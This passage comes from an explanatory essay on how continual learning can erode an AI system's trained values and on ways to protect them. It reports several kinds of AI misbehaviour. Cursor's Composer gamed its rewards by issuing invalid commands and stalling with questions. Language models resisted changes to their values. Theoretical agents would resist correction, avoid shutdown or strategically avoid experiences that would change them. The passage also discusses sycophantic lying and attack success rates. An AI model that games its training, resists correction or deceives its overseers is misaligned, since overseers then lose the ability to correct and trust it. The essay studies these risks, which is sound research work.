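Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects the old one.

Suppose a network has two weights, both at 1 after the first task, and the new task's loss is lowest with both at 3, so that $L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac12(\theta_1-3)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta_2-3)^2$. The old task depends heavily on the first weight ($F_1 = 9$) and very little on the second ($F_2 = 0.25$). With $\lambda = 1$, each weight settles at $(3+F_i)/(1+F_i)$. The first moves only to 1.2, while the second moves to 2.6 and accounts for most of the improvement on the new task. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 keeps the first weight at 1.02 but also limits the second to 1.57, so the network learns less of the new task.

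The method stores only two numbers per weight and needs no old data. But it doesn't guarantee that the trained behavior will last. A new task with a large enough error will still move the important weights, and the importance estimates become less reliable as the weights move away from the values they had when the estimates were made.

Rehearsal, also called replay, mixes old examples into the new training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared six continual-learning methods, including elastic weight consolidation, on three language models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights as they learned to do math, write code or classify opinions. A form of rehearsal called DER best balanced safety and usefulness. It stores old examples along with the network's original outputs and trains the network to keep reproducing those outputs. DER remained effective even when a large share of the new data was harmful.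 However, Chen and colleagues point out that rehearsal requires storing the old data, which may be private. A system that learned for decades would also need a way to choose what to rehearse.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Projection works on each update before it reaches the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used it for the reverse of the purpose here: they wanted safety training to leave a model's general abilities intact. They took up to 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers and computed the gradient for each set, meaning the direction in weight space that changes the model's error on those examples fastest. They then subtracted from every safety update $g$ whatever part of it lay along those directions:

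$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the protected directions. With two weights and one protected direction, $(1,0)$, an update of $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$.

In one experiment, ordinary safety training cut the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a hard test of factual recall from 3.33% to 1.57%. With projection, the model scored 3.35% and also did better on a test of harmful requests. The protection was less complete for Llama-3.1-8B. Two rounds of safety training reduced its score for following instructions from 67% to 43%, or to 58% with projection. One training run took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and just over 4 hours with a large amount of general data mixed in.

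Sun and colleagues guarantee only that projection preserves performance on the reference examples "to first order", which means for steps so small that the gradient hardly changes along the way. Real steps are larger, and the protected directions go out of date as the weights change. When the researchers computed the directions only once, the factual-recall score fell to 1.50%, no better than with no protection.

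The same mathematics would apply if the reference examples showed safe behavior and the updates came from new experience, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence comes from O-LoRA, a method related to projection that gives each new task a small set of extra weights and keeps its changes perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. Bach and colleagues compared it with their own method.

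### Choosing what to learn from

Bach and colleagues looked for the training examples that most damage a model's safety training, scoring each by the size of its gradient, which is roughly how much training on it changes the weights. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples with the largest gradients, its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get past its safety training, rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. With 3,000 medium-gradient examples, it rose only to 5.8%. The damaging examples tended to be questions with very short target answers where the safety-trained model would have given a long reply. Training on them seemed to move the model back toward its behavior before safety training.

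The resulting method discards examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The researchers tested it on three models, each trained successively on general instructions, school math, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over these four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
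|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on changes in the model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-gradient examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation was unreliable. It halved the rate for one model and barely helped another, and on a second set of attacks it raised LLaMA's rate from 27.8% to 31.0%. Bach and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which protects weights that matter for tasks but not necessarily those that matter for safety. O-LoRA did much better on safety, but it lowered Qwen2.5's average task score from 59.1 to 55.7. The results for O-LoRA and data selection varied so much from stage to stage that the gap between them may not mean much.

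Data selection used 51% more computation than ordinary fine-tuning and comes with no guarantee. Even the best result for Qwen2.5, 10.2%, is about five times the original model's rate. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

A more basic problem for a lifelong learner is that this method discards much of the most surprising experience, since a large gradient often means that the model's prediction was far off. Discarding that experience helps preserve trained behavior, but a model that does so will not discover much. Google's Titans design instead updates its memory when the input is surprising.

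### Limiting where the weights can go

With a simple enough network, researchers can prove that no update will do a specified kind of damage. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. They give each weight a range around its current value and calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy when all weights are within their ranges. An optimizer widens the ranges for as long as this bound meets the requirement. The network can then learn from any data by any method, as long as any weight that leaves its range is moved back to the nearest end of it.

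Checking a box takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. The guarantee is statistical, because the researchers can check the requirement only on a sample. For accuracy measured on $N$ examples, with a permitted failure probability of $\beta$, the worst case has to beat the requirement by a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 examples and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.039, so the network's worst-case score on the sample would have to be at least 93.9% to certify 90% accuracy. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on further examples of the same kind. The network could still give a terrible answer to a particular question or do badly on other kinds of question.

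The bounds also get looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. In the tests with language models, the researchers avoided this by keeping the models fixed and putting the box around a single layer on top. This layer took the models' numerical summaries of texts and learned to recognize hate speech or classify opinions. It could learn new datasets, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy, while keeping a useful guarantee on the first one.

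Choosing a good box also depends on knowing what the network will learn next. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the network reached only 20% accuracy on its second task inside an ordinary box. Using data from the first task to decide which weights to hold fixed raised this to about 39%. Using a sample of the second task's data raised it to 73%, but a network that keeps learning usually won't have data from its future tasks.

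*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the weights for a different purpose. Developers often release a model in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. If neighboring levels are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, any value between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. The method lets each weight move only within its own interval, so rounding the updated weights always gives back the released file. Developers can also store an update separately and remove it by subtracting it.

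A model with 8 billion weights learned six sets of facts, one after another, while rehearsing the earlier sets. At the end, its recall of each earlier set was at least 92.8% of what it had been when it first learned that set. But its plasticity, measured as the share of a new set that it learned, fell by half, from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last. In a separate sequence, rehearsal raised retention of the first set after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%.

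The intervals also fill up, and developers then have to round the updated weights into a new file. In some runs, this rounding changed up to a third of the stored values.

Liu and colleagues guarantee that the released model can be recovered. They do not claim that its safety tests still apply to the updated model, and one of their failed updates shows that a change too small to alter the rounded file can still ruin a model. The update had gone badly wrong in training, and moving every weight back inside its interval did not repair it. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was about 2 million, compared with less than 30 for the released model.

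### Repeated character training

Developers could also accept some drift and keep correcting it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model a little character training, which teaches it traits such as honesty, before each daily redeployment.

This is so far a proposal, but one company already updates a model often enough to use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the software company Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, about every five hours. Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs tests before release. The process they describe includes no character training.

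Cursor's account shows what character training would have to counteract. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Character training might have discouraged the first habit, since it resembles cheating, but may not have discouraged the second, since asking a question seems polite.

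A simple model shows what repeated correction could achieve. Suppose each day's learning adds an amount of drift $d$, and each session of character training removes a fraction $c$ of everything that has built up. The drift left after each session then levels off at

$$\frac{(1-c)\,d}{c}$$

If each session removes half the drift, the amount left afterward levels off at one day's worth; if each removes a tenth, it levels off at nine days' worth. But $c$, the fraction removed, may not stay constant. A network that is losing plasticity would respond less and less to correction, and drift that character training does not address would keep accumulating.

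The training may also have side effects. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports that most character-trained models acquire the intended traits. Because fine-tuning is known to have unintended effects, the study also scored each model on the value lists its developers had used for the other models. Daily sessions would repeat any such side effect hundreds of times a year. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for character training that survives later changes to the weights, which would reduce the need to repeat it.

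### Protecting what a system wants

These experiments measured refusals, recalled facts and correct labels. Preserving a system's behavior on such tests is different from preserving its values, because different values can produce the same behavior. An assistant that has learned "don't get caught being misleading" could pass the same honesty test as one that has learned "don't be misleading", and any of these methods might preserve the wrong lesson as faithfully as the right one. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* says that researchers still need a clearer idea of how language models represent goals and values. Without one, nobody can write a requirement about values for Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues to prove.

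A brain-like AGI might be easier to protect if it stored its values in separate weights. None of the experiments used such a system, so what follows is reasoning from their results. In the earlier formula, a situation's value is $w\cdot\phi$, with features $\phi$ from the world model and value weights $w$. Programmers could put a very large penalty on changes to $w$, but that would nearly pause value updates, and the features would still change. A certified box around $w$ alone would have the same problem. In the language-model tests, the features that the boxed weights acted on never changed, but an AGI's programmers would need a new proof each time the world model's learning changed those features. They could extend the box to the world model's weights, but the bounds get looser in deeper networks, and the box would limit what the AGI could learn.

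Projection could deal with changing features more directly. If learning changes the features of a situation by $\Delta\phi$, the situation's value changes by $w\cdot\Delta\phi$. Programmers could collect situations whose value should stay the same and remove the part of each world-model update that would change those values. With $w = (2,-1)$, a change of $(1,2)$ could go ahead, because $2\times1 - 1\times2 = 0$, whereas a change of $(1,0)$ would raise the value by 2. The AGI could keep learning about those situations without valuing them any more or less.

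But someone would have to choose the situations, and new technology would keep creating ones nobody had listed. Some values also ought to change as the AGI learns. For example, an AGI that discovers a medicine is poisonous should stop wanting to give it to people.

Data selection may benefit the most from separating the world model from the learned values. The world model could learn from every surprise, while a filter kept the examples that produce the largest gradients from changing the values. The AGI could then make a startling discovery without a sudden, large change in what it wanted. But people's attempts to correct a badly mistaken value would also produce large gradients, so the filter would discard them. Programmers could exempt their corrections from the filter, but they would have to notice the mistake first.

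## Systems that choose the experiences that will change them

In Bach and colleagues' experiments, the researchers selected the training examples. A system that acts in the world selects many of its own, because its actions determine which rewards it receives and therefore which of its values change.

This can make a big difference to the assistant whose users approve of 70% of its candid reports and 90% of its flattering ones. When it tried both kinds equally often, a head start for candor lasted only 17 tries of each. If it instead always writes the kind it currently values more, with candor starting at 1 and flattery at 0, the value of candor falls on average toward 0.7 and settles there. The assistant never writes a flattering report, so the value of flattery stays at 0 and the preference for candor lasts, even though the assistant is still learning.

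Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually add some random experiments, known as exploration, because a learner that never tries anything new can get stuck with a poor option. If one report in a hundred were an experiment with flattery, flattery would pass 0.7 on its fifteenth try, so it would take over after about 1,500 reports.

### Deliberate incomplete exploration

That assistant stays candid by luck, since it doesn't know what flattery would do to it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers an AGI that does know. He compares it to his own choice to avoid cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. Since he never smokes, he never gets the reward that would teach him to want cigarettes. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", meaning that an agent deliberately avoids certain situations because of how they would change what it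 wants. To do this, the agent has to understand its own learning well enough to predict the change.

The tactic protects whatever values the agent already has. An honest AGI might turn down a job in sales because it expects that success would make it manipulative. An AGI that has come to enjoy unchecked power might avoid any project that requires sharing decisions with people, because it expects that it would come to like sharing them. Programmers would welcome the first choice and be alarmed by the second, but each is sensible given the AGI's current values. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar. Byrnes finds the term's negative tone misleading, because the same behavior can keep good values from being corrupted.

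An AGI might also have more direct methods, such as changing its own learning rates or building a successor with different code for updating desires. Byrnes imagines it giving itself a button to pause, inspect and undo each update before the update reaches its weights.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from the year before, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any capable AI would behave this way. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so it would see a change that subtly altered its goals as disastrous. If an agent that loves books let an arsonist give it the goal of burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it originally wanted.

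Omohundro didn't think programmers could solve the problem by forbidding self-modification. If they gave an AI a kind of revulsion at editing its own code, it could build another agent to do the work.

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* (2016) makes the argument with the example of Gandhi, who is offered a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. Preferences are reflectively stable if an agent that could change them would choose to keep them. Yudkowsky separates wanting stable preferences from being able to keep them, which takes skill. An early AGI might want very much to preserve its goals and still misjudge which changes would preserve them.

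The argument applies to agents that care about what happens later. Byrnes gives the example of a man partway through a years-long nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He would turn it down, because accepting would make the project fail. Byrnes expects any AGI worthy of the name to have some desires about the future, since it would get little done without them. In some experiments, language models have behaved as though they were trying to keep further training from changing their values.

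### Which self-modifying agents keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the most careful version of the argument, using a mathematical model of idealized agents that can rewrite their own goals. A utility function $u$ scores each step from 0 to 1 by how well things are going. At every step, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have from then on. It adds up the scores it expects, discounting later steps by $\gamma$ as in the temporal-difference rule.

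Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose good chess earns an average of 0.5 per step, careless chess earns 0.1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A steady score of $r$ per step is then worth $r/(1-\gamma) = 10r$ in total.

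| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it assumes will choose its later moves | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present self | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its rewritten self | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself and then has no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite because it overlooks the effect on its later moves, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent expects one more good move, worth 0.5, followed by careless play worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so it refuses the rewrite.

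Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself into versions that also choose optimally by its original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new version would do worse in a situation that could arise, switching to it has a lower expected value than staying the same, so an agent that chooses optimally doesn't switch. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict improvement. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

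The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know exactly what each modification would do, and nobody else can modify it. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on which modifications it has made. A realistic agent might also cheat in another way that the proof does not rule out, by tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

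Goal preservation can also be the wrong outcome. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because experiments usually involve some loss by its current standards.

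The last two problems would matter most for a brain-like AGI. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary reward learning as self-modification, because a learning algorithm follows a single fixed policy even as its estimates change. So their theorem does not imply that an AGI's learned values would stay the same. But an AGI in Byrnes's design would judge plans by its current learned values, and its world model would eventually include how those values change. Before then, it would resemble the ignorant agent and have experiences that changed it in ways it did not foresee. Afterwards, it would be more like the realistic agent. If that is right, it would end up defending whatever values it had when it came to understand how they change, and programmers who wanted to correct those values might have to do so before then.

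### Wanting to change

Even Omohundro allowed exceptions to his claim that AI systems will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and the agent expected never to need it. It might also give itself a real desire for revenge, and let its rivals see this, so that they would believe its threats.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler (*Philosophical Studies*), raises a more radical objection. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but the paper argues that an agent that drops a goal makes no mistake about means and ends. The agent pursues the goal while it has it, and it can't fail at a goal it no longer has. This seems right for a goal that simply fades. It is less convincing for Gandhi's pill, because taking the pill is an action, and he can foresee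 that it would lead to deaths. A realistic agent likewise compares the consequences of its options before it acts.

Byrnes gives a simpler reason for doubt. He considers goal preservation a very strong default, but an AGI that wants to shape the distant future may also want other things, some of which might lead it to accept or even seek a change in its desires. Radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet plenty of adults are happy with how their desires have changed over the decades. Byrnes admits that a cynic could dismiss the adults' satisfaction as rationalization, since nobody can choose not to grow older; people who seek out change are therefore better evidence.

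The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why such choices are hard to make rationally. Her most famous example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but they also say no human can understand what it is like. You can't work out how good the new life would be for you, because you have never experienced anything like it. Becoming a vampire would also change your preferences, so it isn't clear whether you should decide by the ones you have now or the ones you would have afterwards. Paul thinks having a child can be like this. She suggests that people can still choose rationally if they base the decision on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

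Agnes Callard thinks this puts too much weight on a single moment of decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a slower process, in which people work toward values they can't yet fully appreciate. A student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more to classical music than she can hear, though she knows her present reasons for listening are inadequate. Callard argues that these reasons are still rational, because they point toward the better ones the student hopes to have later.

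Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent couldn't aspire in this sense. It scores every future by its present utility function, so if it doesn't value music now, coming to love music wouldn't raise a future's score. Humans seem to get around this partly through other people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes Bob, whose friends and favorite celebrities all admire wine connoisseurs. Bob takes up wine because he enjoys the thought of their approval, and in time he becomes proud of his expertise. An AGI with a similar social drive might deliberately take on new values, but Byrnes worries that it would learn to impress the people it admired without becoming what they hoped it would be.

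### Small changes that add up

An agent can also end up with values it would have rejected by accepting a series of small changes. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with "Murder-Gandhi". This time the pill reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1%, and it comes with a million dollars. A 99% Gandhi is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts and is then offered the same deal again.

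Suppose Gandhi would be comfortable at 95% of his original pacifism but no lower. After five pills he is at 95%, and the Gandhi who decides whether to take a sixth cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. Twenty such steps, each acceptable to him when he takes it, remove all of his pacifism and leave him with a hundred million dollars that he no longer has much interest in spending on saving lives.

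Gandhi could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but he would give up five million dollars for charity that he could have earned at almost no risk. Alexander recommends that Gandhi commit in advance to stopping at five pills. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that an arbitrary point can work as a boundary if everyone treats it as special. The commitment has to be binding because, once Gandhi is at 95%, he would rather have the fence at 90%.

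A fence can sometimes work without a friend to enforce it. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night, when ten more minutes of play always seems worth more than ten minutes of sleep. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, he can later see his choice as stopping at midnight or playing until dawn.

Gandhi slides only if he fails to look ahead. A realistic agent would predict what each later version of itself would choose, and would refuse the first pill unless it could make the fence hold. This prediction is easy for Gandhi because his pills are labeled with how much they will change him, but ordinary experiences have no such labels. A brain-like AGI would receive a long series of tiny updates, each perhaps too small to notice, so to use a fence it would need some way to measure how much it had already changed. A snapshot (a saved copy) of its earlier self could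 serve as the friend in the story, if the AGI or its programmers had arranged beforehand to let that earlier self object.

### Steering without meaning to

A learner can also shape its future experience without foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners whose behavior changes the data they later receive. For example, a news site's recommendation system that is rewarded for predicting clicks can improve by learning what its readers like, or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict.

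The researchers wanted to know when a learner would act to increase its future reward even though its designers had built it to ignore the future. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced its reward by 0.5 on the current step and increased it by 1 on the next. The designers set the discount factor to 0, so that only the current step's reward counted, and an agent that worked as intended would never cooperate.

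Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the agents often cooperated. Each one still learned only from immediate reward, but the selection process favored those that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even without selection, a standard algorithm called Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it attributed rewards from its previous cooperation to its present cooperation.

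Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, and it made readers' interests change faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused extra change in interests only in those that were right more than 60% of the time, so the problem appeared as the systems became competent. The simulation made readers' interests change somewhat under any algorithm, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

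The researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the same environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made to its own copy. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Six years later, a commercial product did something similar. Cursor's Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which in effect removed its failures from its training data. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that it understood this. A brain-like AGI could learn to filter its own training data in the same way, long before it knew enough about itself to avoid a bad influence on purpose. Making it shortsighted might not help, since Krueger and colleagues' agents were supposed to be shortsighted too.

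### Relying on the AGI's foresight

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes uses an imaginary argument between a pessimist and an optimist to test his hope that an AGI with unlocked values would preserve the ones that matter to it.

The pessimist considers an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect social norms. It might never break a norm, yet gradually shift the norms until people accepted a future of endless artificial bliss. This resembles Murder-Gandhi's slide, except that society's values change instead of the AGI's. The optimist replies that the AGI's respect for norms needn't be shortsighted, so it would notice the pattern and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead. The pessimist responds that the AGI would still face trade-offs, and that its other desires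 at the time might outweigh its concern for the future.

Byrnes concludes that the problem is not hopeless in principle, but that the AGI's different desires would have to be balanced, and he doesn't know what settings would achieve that. In a footnote, he writes that he expects his plans to be reflectively stable "if they work at all", but that he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

The hope also requires the AGI to have good values before it can defend them. It would have to predict how new experiences would affect it, which Paul thinks people often cannot do, and recognize slow changes as well as sudden ones. If several AGIs were competing, the optimist's point about a single planner would no longer apply, and the AGIs' values might drift much as human culture does.

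An AGI that can foresee how an experience would change it must still decide which changes to refuse, so foresight does not settle the value drift dilemma either. Byrnes would leave that decision to the AGI, so a great deal depends on the values it has when it starts making such choices.

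## Raising a system instead of training it on a dataset

If an AGI comes to defend whatever values it has when it first understands its own learning, its early experiences matter a great deal. Developers usually train a language model on a huge text dataset in random order. A brain-like AGI would learn from its surroundings and the people it met, so its developers could not assemble all its training data in advance. Several researchers have proposed raising such a system, which means choosing the order of its early experiences, who it interacts with and what feedback it gets.

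### From Turing's child machine to model raising

The idea is about as old as AI research. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state, its education and its other experience. He thought programming an adult mind directly might take sixty people fifty years, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected to try several child machines to see which learned best.

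Turing thought this education would need language as well as reward and punishment. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, so a teacher who could give only rewards and punishments would need about 20 of them to pick out one possibility in a million. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine, but to be able to predict its behavior to some extent.

Developmental robotics, which builds robots that learn from experience as infants do, took up the idea half a century later. Weng, McClelland and colleagues contrasted it with ordinary engineering, where programmers start from a task and write software for it, in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001). In their approach, engineers design a body and a general learning program without knowing what the robot's future owners will teach it. They then switch the robot on and let people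 "raise" it by interacting with it in real time.

Their example was a robot called SAIL. After people had pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could navigate similar corridors on its own. A "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did. This training was meant to teach SAIL skills, not to give it a conscience.

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about values. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) compares current practice to civilizing an adult who grew up among wolves. He would instead teach a lifelong-learning AGI values in stages matched to what it could understand and do, much as a child who learns to avoid tantrums may become a more responsible adult. He would also give it innate traits that make it easier to teach. Minai hopes the AGI would come to find violating its early values "mentally intolerable",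 but he accepts that stress or bad influences could still undo them, as they can in people.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply the idea to language models. They would use an existing language model to rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I". *Moby Dick* would become a book that "I" am reading today, and a lesson about kindness would become a conversation with a grandfather. Lessons on honesty would start with simple definitions, then move to historical cases of corruption, and then to hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The dataset would still be fixed, though, so the grandfather would give the same answer whatever the new model had learned. The model would get a planned curriculum and simulated social interaction, but no feedback on anything it did.

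*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) adds explicit rules that a computer can check. The program compares possible actions by the rules each would break, starting with the most important. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying breaks only the lower-ranked rule about truthfulness, so the program prefers the lie. When two actions break the same rules, it reports that it can't decide, and a teacher can turn the case into a new lesson. This seems a useful way to find gaps in the system's upbringing. But the program depends on some other system to recognize what counts as a lie or manipulation, and a lifelong learner's understanding of those concepts would keep changing.

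### What the upbringing might consist of

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes proposes combining suitable innate social instincts with suitable life experience. The two instincts that matter most to him are "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend or hero thinks well of you. He would leave out the human tendencies to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights, though he thinks removing them could have side effects.

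The AGI could get much of its early experience by watching people on YouTube and learning to predict what they do and feel. Byrnes puts unusual weight on learning by watching, partly because the anthropologist David Lancy found that direct teaching is rare in most cultures. Developers could also play the videos faster than real time and label which characters are happy or deserve admiration.

Watching other people can exercise Sympathy Reward, but it can't teach the AGI what people think of it. For that, Byrnes suggests conversation, in which a person asks for help with a problem, the AGI solves it and the person says "great!" Unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire, developers could choose whose approval the AGI wants by using software to recognize those people and raising their value in the AGI's world model.

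The AGI would also need practice at making decisions. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting", which starts with strong guidance and gradually hands over authority, beginning in limited areas. An AGI might first recommend purchases, then make small ones, and eventually run a budget. The paper also proposes that people negotiate an AI's principles with it.

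Giving an AGI authority gradually limits the damage from its early mistakes. This is less useful for judging its character, because an AGI with a small budget may have nothing worth stealing. People could also find it difficult to take authority back once the AGI is much more capable than they are.

### Admiring people first or liking the activity first

Developers would want an AGI to take pride in virtues such as honesty. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways that people come to be proud of something, using the example of a wine connoisseur named Bob. On the "person-first" route, Bob takes up wine because his friends and favorite celebrities admire connoisseurs. On the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves drinking wine. He gets excited when other people talk about it, so he comes to admire them, and he becomes proud of being a connoisseur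 because they would approve.

Suppose developers try the person-first route by choosing an honest man named Hugh and making the AGI want his approval. They can't easily choose which of his preferences the AGI will notice. Only some of the things Hugh approves of involve honesty, but he shows approval every time. So, like the flattering assistant, the AGI would probably learn to come across as the kind of AGI that Hugh likes, and would lie to him whenever that worked better.

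On the desire-first route, Byrnes would start by giving the AGI an innate dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things, which have little to do with morality. He thinks these can develop into pride in being honest and clear with other people, which is how he explains his own scrupulousness about honesty. An AGI with this pride, which Byrnes calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", would want to work out what is true and share it, even if Hugh disliked the answer.

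The plan's weak point is the step from understanding to honesty. Any goal-seeking agent benefits from understanding the world, whether or not it is honest. A con artist, for example, needs to understand his victims very well. Byrnes attributes the step partly to a kind of "cross-talk" in the brain, in which a person's own excitement about a subject affects how they imagine other people reacting to it. He is unsure how this works. He also concedes that the plan looks convoluted, and that he may like it partly because the resulting AGI would have a familiar temperament.

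He would still include approval from real people. The AGI is supposed to share its insights with them, and wanting their approval can encourage respect for their wishes as well as sycophancy. He has a preference about which motive should be stronger, but he doesn't know the right balance.

### The same upbringing with different innate drives

Yudkowsky objects to the popular suggestion of raising an AGI in a loving family instead of building in the instincts. He argues that children respond to loving parents because evolution gave them the machinery to do so, and that an AI that only wants to make paperclips would still want to make them after a happy childhood. Byrnes adds that people sometimes raise wolves or chimpanzees at home with great affection, and that these stories often end in terrible injuries.

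In the best-known experiment of this kind, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee named Gua alongside their son Donald for nine months, starting in 1931. Gua was about seven months old at the start, and Donald was ten months old. The Kelloggs dressed, fed and treated the two as much alike as they could. Gua learned to obey spoken requests and eat with a spoon, and at first she did better than Donald on many tests. But she never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food calls.

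The experiment shows that the same home can produce very different abilities in two species. It provides much less evidence about values, because both infants were too young to have settled ones and it ended before Gua grew up.

Twin studies examine smaller innate differences, between one human and another. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If the twins in each pair grow up together, and if parents treat both kinds of twin about equally alike, researchers can estimate the contributions of genes ($h^2$) and the shared home ($c^2$) to differences between people:

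$$h^2 = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad c^2 = 2r_F - r_I$$

Here $r_I$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_F$ the correlation between fraternal twins. If these are 0.50 and 0.27, genes account for 46% of the variation and the shared home for 4%. The other half comes from measurement error and whatever makes identical twins in the same home differ. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined 2,748 publications on twins and found that, averaged across all kinds of human traits, genes account for 49% of the variation and the shared environment for 17%. In most studies of adult personality, the estimated effect of the shared home is close to zero.

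Callousness, meaning a lack of guilt and empathy, fits this pattern. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) analysed teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. They found that genes accounted for about 67% of the difference between the most callous children and the average child, and that the shared home accounted for very little.

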